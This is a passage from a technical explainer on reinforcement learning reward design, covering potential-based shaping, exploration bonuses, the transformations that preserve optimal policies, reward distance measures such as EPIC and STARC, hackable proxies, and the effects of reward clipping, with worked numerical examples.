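A designer may want to improve the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe, with a shaping term that Harutyunyan and colleagues write as

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The additions still cancel because the agent pays back exactly the number it received. If a state had a potential of 5 when the agent arrived and an update has since raised it to 8, the next move must subtract 5.

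Shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to setting initial Q-values. According to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, it is an open question how quickly the potential can change without making the learner unstable.

Advice often concerns actions, such as "turn right here". In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan let the potential depend on the action as well as the state:

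F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 5 and 4 and potentials of 3 and 0. The learned values are then 2 and 4, so an agent that picks the action with the larger value chooses the wrong one. To choose correctly, it must first add the potentials back, which restores 5 and 4.

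Such potentials are awkward to design. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage one action and sets its potential to 1 and all others to 0. Without discounting, taking that action earns a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1, which penalises the action the expert wanted to encourage.

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way for experts to directly specify the extra reward they want. Alongside its Q-values, the agent learns a second set of values, trained on the negative of the expert's reward. The current estimates of these values serve as a changing, action-dependent potential. Once they converge, the shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that if the second set of values starts at 0, the agent has nothing to add back to its Q-values and the optimal policy is unchanged.

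One experiment tested this on a 20 by 20 grid, with the goal in the bottom right corner and a reward for every move right or down. When the agent received this reward directly, it found a loop that earned reward, as in the bicycle example, and its performance got worse over time. With the conversion, the agent learned faster than one without advice.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof. For an agent that makes a decision at time t, the sum leaves −Φ at time t, not −Φ at the start of training. The second set of values may start at 0, but it changes during training, so the learned Q-values contain a bias that differs between actions. The converse of the 1999 theorem also gives a reason for suspicion. If the shaping reward ends up equal to the expert's reward on average, the agent could be rewarded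 for following harmful advice from the expert.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the method can change the optimal policy. When they corrected it by adding back the current potential, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative, PIES (policy invariant explicit shaping), biases the agent towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces the bias to zero. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the agent eventually learns without advice.

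### Exploration bonuses

Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, are the hardest additions to make without changing the optimal policy. They are useful in games where the agent almost never scores by chance. One common method, random network distillation (RND), trains a neural network to predict a random function of each game screen and rewards the agent when the prediction is poor, as it usually is for new screens. The bonus for a given screen falls as the screen becomes familiar, so it depends on the agent's whole history. The bonus can also distract the agent. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with RND tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

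*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to potentials that depend on anything, including past training runs, as long as the agent's current action doesn't affect the expected total of the shaping terms still to come. Its method, PBIM, gives the bonuses as usual and cancels them all at the last step. With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 on the first two steps of a three-step run, the penalty on the last step is (1 + 0.9)/0.81, or about 2.35, which makes the discounted total 0. In two small grid tasks, PBIM kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes made learning faster.

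The same group then tested PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, and it failed completely. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that the final deduction has to make up for all the discounting since the start of the run. At γ = 0.99, this multiplies the deduction by about 600 in a run of 640 steps, the longest in the earlier tests, and by more than 10¹⁹ in a run of 4,500 steps, which is possible in Montezuma's Revenge. Penalties of about this size appeared in training, and the agent quickly settled on standing still and never scored.

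They also tested a more general method called GRM, which takes back each bonus after a fixed delay. Short delays worked best in trial runs, so they used a delay of one step. Their new method, ADOPS, adjusts a bonus only if it would change which actions look better than the current policy. It keeps separate estimates of future game rewards and future bonuses. Suppose these are 10 and 2 under the current policy, for a total of 12. An action that leads to 9 in game rewards and 5 in bonuses is worse for the game, but its total of 14 makes it look better than the current policy, so ADOPS cuts its bonus until the total is just below 12. If another action leads to 11 in game rewards and no bonuses, ADOPS raises its total from 11 to 12. A variant called ADOPES phases in these corrections during training because early estimates are poor.

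| Method | Treatment of the RND bonus | Runs | Game score compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM | Takes back everything at the last step | 1 per version | Always 0 |
| GRM | Takes back each bonus one step later | 10 per version | Lower (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031 for two versions) |
| PIES | Reduces the bonus to 0 by mid-training | 20 | Lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | Corrects bonuses that would change the ranking | 20 | Higher |
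| ADOPES | Phases in the same corrections | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

PIES did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The theory guarantees the right optimum once the bonus reaches zero, but the agent apparently still needed the bonus to reach any rewards. ADOPS and its variants all beat PIES, with p-values below 0.0001. The advantage of ADOPES over plain RND is less certain, because it was measured in only one game and several variants were compared.

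ADOPS can use bonuses that aren't differences of potentials because its corrections depend on the game's actual rewards. The 1999 converse applies only to a fixed term that must preserve the optimal policy for every possible reward. But the guarantee for ADOPS depends on the learner, because the proof assumes accurate value estimates and an algorithm that never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Potential-based shaping needs neither assumption to preserve the optimal policy.

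## What is the complete set of transformations that preserve optimal behaviour?

In a fixed environment, a change to the reward preserves the ordering of all policies only if it can be built from three operations: potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Many more changes preserve the optimal policies but reorder the rest.

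A fixed environment here means the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. The theorems below also assume finitely many states and actions and, unless otherwise noted in an example, a discount factor below 1.

### Moving reward between outcomes

The Gamble in the running example pays 70 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 35. A designer could change the two payments to 35 and 35, to 0 and 70, or to 170 and −100. The average is still 35, so no policy's expected return changes. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, after the symbol S′ for the next state. One reward R₂ is an S′-redistribution of another, R₁, if for every state s and action a

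E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)].

Transitions that never happen don't contribute to the average, so the designer can give them any reward. If an action always leads to the same state, redistribution can change only the rewards of these impossible transitions. Redistribution can't change rewards that depend only on the state and the action.

### A test for the optimal policies

A new reward preserves the set of optimal policies if it makes the same actions optimal in every state. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when there is a function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

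E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal under the original reward and for no others.

Ψ is the new optimal value function. The left side is the expected return from taking action a and then receiving the value of the next state. The inequality means no action is worth more than Ψ(s), and the equality means the originally optimal actions are worth exactly Ψ(s). Together they give the Bellman equation for the new reward, which has only one solution when γ is below 1.

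A designer can use the condition to build new rewards. After finding the optimal actions, the designer picks any number Ψ(s) for each state. The designer then sets the expected reward of each optimal action to Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S′)], and sets the expected reward of every other action below the value of this formula for that action.

The condition also gives a test for an existing reward on a small task:

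1. Solve the original task and mark all the optimal actions in each state, including ties.
2. Take one of the original optimal policies and calculate its value in each state under the new reward. These values are Ψ.
3. For each action, calculate the expected new reward plus γ times Ψ of the next state. The new reward passes if this equals Ψ(s) for every marked action and is smaller for every unmarked one.

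If the old policy is still optimal, its values under the new reward must be the new optimal values, so there is no need to search for Ψ.

For example, we can use the task with a far state, a near state and a goal worth 30, where γ = 0.9. In the far state the agent can go forward or wait, and in the near state it can go forward to the goal or go back. Going forward is optimal in both states. We then add a bonus for every forward move, as in the bicycle experiment.

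| State and action | Optimal before? | Worth with a bonus of 10 | Worth with a bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far, forward | Yes | 46 | 36.5 |
| Far, wait | No | 41.4 | 32.85 |
| Near, forward | Yes | 40 | 35 |
| Near, back | No | 41.4 | 32.85 |

The bonus of 10 changes the optimal policy because it makes going back from the near state worth more than going forward. The bonus of 5 leaves the optimal policy unchanged in this environment, as does any positive bonus below about 8, even though it isn't a difference of potentials, since the agent loses nothing when it goes back.

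### The whole ordering

The bonus of 5 does change the ordering of other policies. Suppose one agent moves back and forth between the far and near states forever. Another moves forward from the far state with a probability of only 1% at each step, then goes straight to the goal. Under the original reward, the first agent's return is 0 and the second's is about 2.5. With the bonus, their returns are 26.3 and 3.3. If training moved an agent from the second policy to the first, its return with the bonus would rise sharply, but it would never reach the goal.

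Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if the agent can reach every state, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution, applied in any order. The shaping must use the task's discount factor, and the redistribution must use its transition probabilities. Adding a constant to every reward counts as shaping if the terminal state also receives the constant.

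The proof relies on writing the expected return as a sum over states and actions:

J(π) = Σ (discounted number of times π takes a in s) × (expected reward for a in s).

The first factor, the visit count, depends only on the policy, and the second depends only on the reward, so J is a linear function of the visit counts. The visit counts of all policies fill a solid region, and two linear functions J₁ and J₂ can rank every point in a solid region the same way only if J₂ = aJ₁ + b for some positive a. Scaling the first reward by a and then shaping it with a potential of −b in the starting states gives every policy the same return as the second reward. Skalse and Abate count dimensions to show that any remaining difference between the rewards must come from redistribution and from shaping with an average potential of 0 at the start.

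Keeping the ordering of policies leaves a designer fewer free choices than keeping only the optimal policies. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 40 expected rewards, one for each action in each state. To keep the ordering, the designer can choose 10 potentials and one scale factor, which together determine all 40 rewards. To keep only the optimal policies, with one optimal action per state, the designer can choose 10 values of Ψ and then the rewards of the 30 other actions, subject only to an upper limit on each of those rewards. The designer then has 40 free choices instead of 11.

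Skalse and Abate also count the groups of rewards that share the same optimal policies. Any non-empty set of actions can be optimal in a state, so a task with two states and two actions has only 3 × 3 = 9 such groups, but infinitely many possible policy orderings.

### When the environment changes

Shaping and scaling preserve the ordering under any transition probabilities. But Jenner and Gleave (2022) note in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that redistribution is safe only while those probabilities stay fixed. In an earlier example, replacing rewards of 10 and 2 with 6 and 6 was harmless at even odds but misled the agent once the odds changed.

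The bonus of 5 can fail in the same way. Suppose the last move to the goal succeeds only one time in ten and otherwise leaves the agent in the near state without a bonus. Going forward is still optimal under the original reward. With the bonus, Ψ is 18.4 in the near state and 21.6 in the far state. Going back is therefore worth 0.9 × 21.6 = 19.4, which is more than 18.4, so the agent keeps moving between the two states.

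Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can do almost unlimited damage when the environment changes. Take any reward and any two sets of transition probabilities. Some redistribution leaves every policy's return unchanged in the first environment, but in the second it gives any chosen expected reward to each action whose probabilities differ. With two possible outcomes, this means solving two equations. To keep the Gamble worth 35 at a 50% chance of winning but make it worth 1,000 at 60%, the payments x and y must satisfy

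0.5x + 0.5y = 35
0.6x + 0.4y = 1,000.

The solution is x = 4,860 and y = −4,790. A solution exists whenever the two probabilities differ, but the rewards become more extreme as the probabilities get closer. If the second probability is 51%, x is 48,285. Limiting the size of rewards would therefore limit the damage from a small change in the environment.

This is a problem for methods that learn a reward from demonstrations, because a reward and its redistributions fit the same demonstrations equally well. A reward learned in a simulator could fit the data perfectly and still be almost arbitrary for actions that work slightly differently in the real world. The theorem doesn't apply if rewards depend only on the state and action, since redistribution then changes nothing.

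Two rewards can rank policies alike in every environment even if shaping and scaling can't turn one into the other. Skalse and Abate give an example in which only one action in one state has a non-zero reward. The first reward is 1 if the action leaves the agent in that state and 0.5 if it moves the agent to another. The second is 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving. Whatever the transition probabilities, both rewards rank policies by how often they take that action. This doesn't contradict the 1999 converse, which is about an added term that must preserve optimal policies for every possible original reward.

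### How far apart are two rewards?

A learned reward is rarely exactly equivalent to the true one. Jenner and Gleave searched for the shaping potential that made a reward as simple as possible, so that people could inspect it more easily. On a 10-by-10 grid, this recovered something close to a plain reward at the goal, even after they had disguised it with random shaping. Rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations stayed noisy. Shaping couldn't remove this noise, so it probably reflected real errors. Judging how serious such errors are requires a measure of distance between rewards.

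*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that comparing two rewards number by number doesn't reliably show whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking the same. If a reward's values are all close to zero, its negative is numerically almost identical, yet it ranks policies in the opposite order.

**EPIC.** Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first removes any shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action and next state are drawn at random from fixed distributions, and let M be the average of m over all states. The standardised reward is

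C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

This standardisation shapes R with m as the potential, then shifts it by a constant. If R was already shaped, the averages in m change by just enough to cancel that shaping, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same standardised form.

The next step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The correlation does not depend on the rewards' scale. The distance between the rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when they are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are exactly opposite.

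Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. Suppose the true rewards for entering A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, and the learned ones are 3, 1 and 2. With uniform distributions, standardising subtracts 2 from each reward, giving 1, 0, −1 and 1, −1, 0. The correlation and the EPIC distance are both 0.5. Training an agent on the learned reward wouldn't reveal the error, because the agent would correctly go to A. If A later became unreachable, the agent would go to C, the user's least favourite state.

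A small EPIC distance D limits the loss from using the optimal policy for the learned reward in place of the true optimal policy. The loss in true return is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards and K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that the two policies make. The bound holds for any transition probabilities, so it can cover environments that nobody has tested. But it can be very loose. With a uniform coverage distribution, 10 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 400, and at γ = 0.9 the loss is then limited only to 64,000 times ‖R‖D.

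EPIC gives no lower bound on the loss from using the wrong reward, and Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance can give one for all environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good, so using the wrong reward causes no loss. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where their values may be inaccurate.

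**STARC.** Skalse, Motwani and colleagues designed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) for a single known environment. One version starts with any fixed policy and its value function V, and replaces each reward by

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

Averaging over the next state removes redistribution, and using V as a potential removes shaping. This leaves how much better or worse action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Dividing all these numbers by their overall size then removes scaling. The last step measures the ordinary distance between the two results, often halved so that it runs from 0 to 1.

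In the example with A, B and C, suppose the agent can move freely between all three states. The STARC distance, computed with a uniformly random policy, is then 0.5, the same as the EPIC distance. If A becomes unreachable, the two rewards rank the remaining states in opposite orders, and the STARC distance rises to 1. If C becomes unreachable instead, both rewards rank A above B, and the STARC distance falls to 0. The EPIC distance stays at 0.5 in both cases if the coverage distribution doesn't change.

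STARC is one of the distances mentioned earlier that limit how much true return an agent can lose by switching to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. For some such switch, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times the same product. The constants depend on the environment but not on the rewards. Any other distance with both guarantees must be within constant factors of STARC.

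Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC's bound for covering only optimal policies. In the small example, the true and learned rewards have the same optimal policy, but an agent following other policies can lose true reward without losing learned reward. An agent that visits A and B equally often earns an average true reward of 2.5 per step and a learned reward of 2. If it switches to visiting only C, its learned reward is still 2, but its true reward drops to 1. That drop is three-quarters of the range in true reward between the best and worst policies.

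STARC requires knowledge of the environment's dynamics, and a small distance in one environment does not guarantee a small distance in another. Skalse and Abate later show that two rewards with the same policy ordering in one environment can be at or arbitrarily near the maximum distance of 1 in another. Any difference in the transition probabilities makes this possible, as does any difference in the discount factor if actions affect the next state. The same conditions appear in their earlier results on optimal policies.

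### How rarely is a proxy safe?

A proxy is a reward that stands in for the true one during training. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if one policy has a higher expected return than another under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. With an unhackable proxy, raising the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return.

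If a designer simplifies the running example by giving Route A and the Gamble a total of 0 and leaving Route B at 100, the proxy ties Route A with the Gamble but never ranks a worse option above a better one. It can still misrank policies that mix the options. Always taking the Gamble has a true return of 35 and a proxy return of 0. Taking Route B 1% of the time and Route A otherwise has a true return of only 30.7 but a proxy return of 1. The proxy is therefore hackable, because it ranks the worse policy higher.

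Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward is always hackable when the agent may choose any stochastic policy, unless the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically or one of them makes all policies tie. Their abstract mentions only the exception for a constant reward, but the theorem also includes the one for identical rankings. Together with the policy-ordering theorem, this means that the only useful unhackable proxies are those that differ from the true reward only by shaping, scaling and redistribution.

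The reason is again that expected return is linear in the visit counts. Unless the two returns increase in exactly the same direction, a small change in the visit counts can raise one and lower the other. Such a change is possible from any policy that gives every action some probability. The same is true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because these sets still allow small changes in every direction.

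For a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither orders the policies the same way nor makes them all tie, provided that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three rooms. If each room is worth 1, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. The rooms' relative values also matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

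Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the policies that the proxy misranks. For example, a proxy for washing dishes gives no credit for solving climate change, but a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to discover how to do that. A hackable proxy can therefore work well in practice, although the theorem can't guarantee it.

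*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive and argues that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the 2022 definition but applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward. Its proof that the repaired reward is unhackable therefore doesn't rule out misrankings among the policies an agent passes through during training.

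## What happens when each reward is clipped, reduced to its sign or compressed?

Clipping rewards, taking their sign or compressing them never reverses the order of two individual rewards. But an agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and these transformations can change which sum is largest. In the running example, clipping makes Route A the best option, so the agent scores 30 instead of 100.

Clipping replaces any reward above +1 by +1 and any below −1 by −1. The sign function replaces every positive reward by +1 and every negative one by −1. Compression applies an increasing nonlinear function, such as a square root. Researchers often call the sign function "clipping" too. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) did so in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they set all positive rewards to 1 and all negative rewards to −1. They warned that this could hurt performance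 because the agent can't tell large rewards from small ones. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still trains on rewards of −1, 0 and +1, and reports raw game scores.

### Why the sums change order

Suppose one run gives a single reward of x + y, and another gives x and then y. Without discounting, the two runs tie. If a function f transforms each reward, they still tie only if

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

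If one run earns rewards x and y and another earns a single reward of x + y, their undiscounted returns are equal. Applying an increasing function f to each reward preserves this tie only if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation for all x and y are multiplications by a positive constant, so any other increasing function breaks some ties. For positive rewards, the square root and the sign function always give the first run the higher return, and clipping at 1 does so whenever x + y is above 1. All three therefore favour many small rewards over one large reward with the same total.

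Skalse and colleagues give a related result for discounted runs. Multiplying rewards by a positive constant always preserves the order of runs, including partial ones. A transformation never preserves this order if it changes the order of possible single rewards or turns a zero reward into a non-zero one. The square root is neither kind of transformation, so whether it preserves the order of runs depends on the environment. Clipping does not preserve the order if two different possible rewards exceed 1, because it makes them equal.

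An example in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) shows that changing the sizes of rewards can change the best policy even when their order stays the same. In the first of two states, a safe action gives a small reward and keeps the agent there. A bold action gives a larger reward but has an even chance of moving the agent to the second state, where it earns nothing for one step before returning. The discount factor is 0.5. With rewards of 1 and 2, always playing safe returns 2 and always acting boldly returns 3.2. With rewards of 9 and 10, playing safe returns 18 and acting boldly returns 16. The bold reward must be more than 1.25 times the safe one to make up for the lost steps. Clipping rewards at 1 turns 1 and 2 into 1 and 1, so an agent trained on the clipped version would wrongly play safe.

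### The running example

The table shows the undiscounted totals after transforming each reward.

| Applied to each reward | Route A | Route B | The Gamble | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 100 | 35 | Route B |
| Clipping or sign | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | Route A |
| Square root | 9.49 | 10 | 4.18 | Route B |
| Logarithm of 1 + r | 7.19 | 4.62 | 2.13 | Route A |

If training moves an agent from Route B to Route A, its clipped return triples while its score falls by 70%, so someone who tracked only the clipped return would think the agent was improving.

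Route B is the better route whenever its final payment exceeds 30. Under the square root, however, the agent chooses Route B only if that payment exceeds 90, and under the logarithm only if it exceeds 1,330. Under clipping, the agent chooses Route A however large the payment is. The actual payment of 100 is enough under the square root, but a payment of 80 would give Route B a transformed total of 8.94, and the agent would take Route A.

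The square root also reverses the order of Route A and the Gamble. The Gamble's true average is 5 higher than Route A's total, but its transformed average is less than half of Route A's transformed total. An agent that never discovered Route B would therefore wrongly choose Route A.

### Counting rewards instead of adding them

When every non-zero reward has a size of at least 1, clipping and the sign function both turn each gain into +1 and each loss into −1, so the undiscounted return is the number of gains minus the number of losses. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes this as optimising the frequency of rewards instead of their sum.

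Depending on the task, counting rewards can be a good substitute for adding up the score. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) notes that collecting many rewards regardless of size suits the design of many Atari games. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) says it can also make the learning problem simpler.

Clipping and the sign function differ when rewards are fractions between −1 and 1. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.2 four times and another gives a reward of 1 once. Clipping leaves these rewards unchanged, so the agent compares 0.8 with 1 and correctly chooses the second option. The sign function turns each reward into 1, so the totals become 4 and 1, and the agent chooses the first option.

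Rescaling the rewards beforehand can prevent clipping from changing the optimal policy. If a designer divides all the rewards in the running example by 100, Route A gives 0.1 three times, Route B gives 1, and the Gamble gives 0.7 or 0. No reward exceeds 1, so clipping has no effect and Route B is still the best choice. Rescaling doesn't help with the sign function, because 0.1 and 10 have the same sign.

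### How much can an agent lose?

Clipping can't do much harm if all non-zero rewards are positive and similar in size. Suppose they all lie between m and M, with m at least 1. Each is then clipped to 1, so the clipped return of a run is N, the discounted number of non-zero rewards collected. The true return lies between mN and MN, and the same bounds hold for averages over many runs.

Let "clip" be a policy that maximises the expected clipped return and "best" a policy that maximises the expected true return J, with the same discount factor. Then

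J(clip) ≥ m × N(clip)
m × N(clip) ≥ m × N(best)
m × N(best) ≥ (m/M) × J(best).

The first line holds because each reward is at least m, the second because no policy collects more rewards than "clip", and the third because each reward is at most M. Together, the three lines imply that the policy trained on clipped rewards earns at least m/M of the best return, whatever the transition probabilities. If training stops at a policy that earns 90% of the highest clipped return, the guarantee falls to 90% of m/M.

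In the running example, m is 10 and M is 100, so the agent is guaranteed at least 10% of the best return. It actually earns 30 out of 100.

The guarantee can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose one button gives a reward of m once and another gives M once. Clipping reduces both rewards to 1, so the agent may settle on the first button and get exactly m/M of the best return. If the second button gives its reward only 99% of the time, its expected clipped reward is 0.99, and the agent strictly prefers the first button even if its expected unclipped reward is lower.

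The same argument works for other functions of positive rewards. If f(r)/r lies between positive bounds a and b, the policy that maximises the transformed return gets at least a/b of the best true return. With the square root and rewards between m and M, this fraction is √(m/M). For rewards between 10 and 100, the guarantee is 32% for the square root, 19% for the logarithm of 1 + r, and 10% for clipping. When Route B gives a reward of 80, the square root guarantees 35% of the best return, and the agent gets 37.5% by taking Route A.

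The formula also covers fractional rewards. The sign function still guarantees only m/M of the best return. Clipping doesn't change rewards below 1, so its guarantee never drops below 1/M, however small m is. With rewards between 0.01 and 1, clipping loses none of the best return, while the sign function could lose 99% of it.

### Losses and chance

No such guarantee is possible when a task has both gains and losses. Suppose an agent can do nothing and get 0, or choose an option with two gains of 1 and a loss of 1,000. The option's true total is −998, but its clipped total is +1, so the agent chooses it. If the agent can repeat the option without discounting, each repetition raises the clipped return by 1 and lowers the true return by 998. The first step of the proof fails because a positive count no longer means a positive return.

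If every non-zero reward is a loss of between m and M, the agent's total loss is at most M/m times the smallest achievable loss. When rewards include both gains and losses, the damage can be unlimited, because clipping lets a small gain cancel a catastrophic loss.

*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) gives a medical example in which designers want to prevent several cured patients from making up for one death. If the reward is +1 for a cure and −1,000 for a death, it takes more than 1,000 cures to outweigh a death. Clipping changes the −1,000 to −1, so two cures are enough. Something similar can happen in the Atari game Asterix. Schaul and colleagues explain that its score counter resets at one million, which the agent experiences as a single reward of −1,000,000. The ideal policy stops collecting points just before the reset, but after clipping, the penalty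 for the reset is no larger than one ordinary reward.

Zap and colleagues propose learning from the order of rewards alone. For each action, their agent estimates how often each level of reward will follow, and then picks the action most likely to give a better reward than a random alternative. This lets a designer treat the worst level separately, for example by making the agent avoid it completely. But the method doesn't preserve the optimal policy for the original numbers. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain reward of 1 and a 40% chance of 100. The certain reward is better 60% of the time, so the agent chooses it and gets 1 instead of an average of 40.

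Clipping has the same fault. It turns the certain reward into 1 and the risky one into an average of 0.4. In a single choice between rewards of size 1 or more, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises the probability of a gain minus the probability of a loss. It would accept a 60% chance of winning 1 with a 40% chance of losing 1,000, because the clipped average is +0.2 even though the true average is −399.4.

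### Combining clipping with safe changes

Two reward functions that are equivalent before clipping may not be equivalent afterwards. If the Gamble gives a reward of 35 in both outcomes instead of 70 or 0, every policy has the same expected return as before, but the Gamble's expected clipped reward doubles from 0.5 to 1.

Potential-based shaping is also no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy if the designer clips the shaped rewards. In the earlier shaping example, Route B gives a reward of 20 at each of its five steps instead of 100 at the end. With clipping, Route B's total is 5 and Route A's is 3, so an agent trained on the clipped rewards prefers Route B. Without shaping, Route B's clipped total is only 1, and the agent prefers Route A. Shaping happens to help here because the better route, Route B, also has more steps.

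Clipping a shaping term can also let an agent gain reward by going round a loop. Suppose three states have potentials of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and there is no discounting. Going round all three gives shaping rewards of 0.8, 0.8 and −1.6, which cancel. Clipping changes the last one to −1, so the agent gains 0.6 on every lap.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language models on tasks with many steps. It clips its shaping reward and does not claim that the result preserves the optimal policy. In three training runs on simulated household tasks, totaling 57,600 attempts, cycles appeared in 1.2–1.5% of attempts, and the extra credit from clipping was 1.1–1.4% of all positive credit. On average, clipping removed slightly more credit than it added. The agents therefore don't seem to have learned to exploit the clipping in these runs, although cycles could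 still be rewarded in a longer run or a different task.

### When is clipping harmless?

Clipping is harmless if no reward exceeds the threshold, because it then leaves every reward unchanged. For example, van Hasselt and colleagues point out that rewards in the Atari game Pong already lie between −1 and +1. A designer who knows the largest possible reward can always set the threshold high enough, but this gives up the benefit of shrinking large rewards.

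Clipping is also harmless if all non-zero rewards have the same size. If every gain is 5 and every loss is −5, clipping divides all rewards by 5, which preserves the ordering of all policies. The sign function and any compression that treats gains and losses alike also preserve this ordering. Weng proves the case with a single non-zero value. For example, if an agent is rewarded only for reaching one kind of goal, any positive reward gives the same optimal policies.

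A year later, Weng, in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, extended this to any two reward values, as long as their order stays the same. Clipping can therefore preserve the optimal policy even when gains and losses are very unequal. Suppose a task never ends and every step gives a reward of either 1 or −1,000. Clipping changes these to 1 and −1, which is the same as multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant. The best policy before and after clipping is the one with the fewest discounted losses. The argument fails if some steps give 0, because there are then three reward values. It fails for the same reason if the task can end, since the terminal state gives 0.

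Even when each episode contains at most one reward, so there is nothing to add up, clipping can change the set of optimal policies if the rewards differ in size. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018) describes a bowling game with a single throw, in which the reward is the number of pins knocked down. With clipped rewards, any policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal. Knocking down all ten is still optimal, but the agent has no incentive to prefer it.

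Taking the square root of each reward avoids these ties because different rewards get different values. It preserves the best choice when each episode has one reward and there is no randomness or discounting, but either randomness or discounting can reverse that choice. For example, an even chance of 100 or 0 averages 50, which is better than a certain reward of 36. After taking square roots, the gamble averages 5 and the certain reward is 6. Similarly, with discounting at γ = 0.9, a reward of 25 after three steps is worth 18.2, more than an immediate reward of 16. After taking square roots, the delayed reward is worth 3.6 and the immediate one 4.

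Some comparisons between collections of rewards stay the same under any increasing transformation. Weng's 2011 paper describes one collection as dominating another when it has at least as many rewards above every threshold. If all rewards are positive and zero stays zero, no increasing function can give the dominated collection a higher total, because the function only determines how much passing each threshold adds to the total. Clipping can make the two totals equal, but it can't reverse their order.

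In the running example, Route B has more rewards of at least 100 than Route A, but fewer of at least 10. Neither route dominates, so which one has the higher total depends on the transformation. If Route B's rewards were 10, 10 and 100 instead, it would dominate. Its total would then be 16.3 under the square root, against 9.49 for Route A, and clipping would give both routes 3. As Weng notes, many pairs of policies can't be ranked by dominance, so a designer usually has to know the sizes of the rewards as well as their order.

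## What happens when the whole return or the learned value is transformed?

In a deterministic task, applying an increasing function to the whole return never changes the best policy. When outcomes are random, only multiplying the return by a positive constant and adding a constant preserves every preference. The same limit applies to algorithms that compress learned values instead of rewards, unless they average over random outcomes before compressing.

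### Tasks without chance

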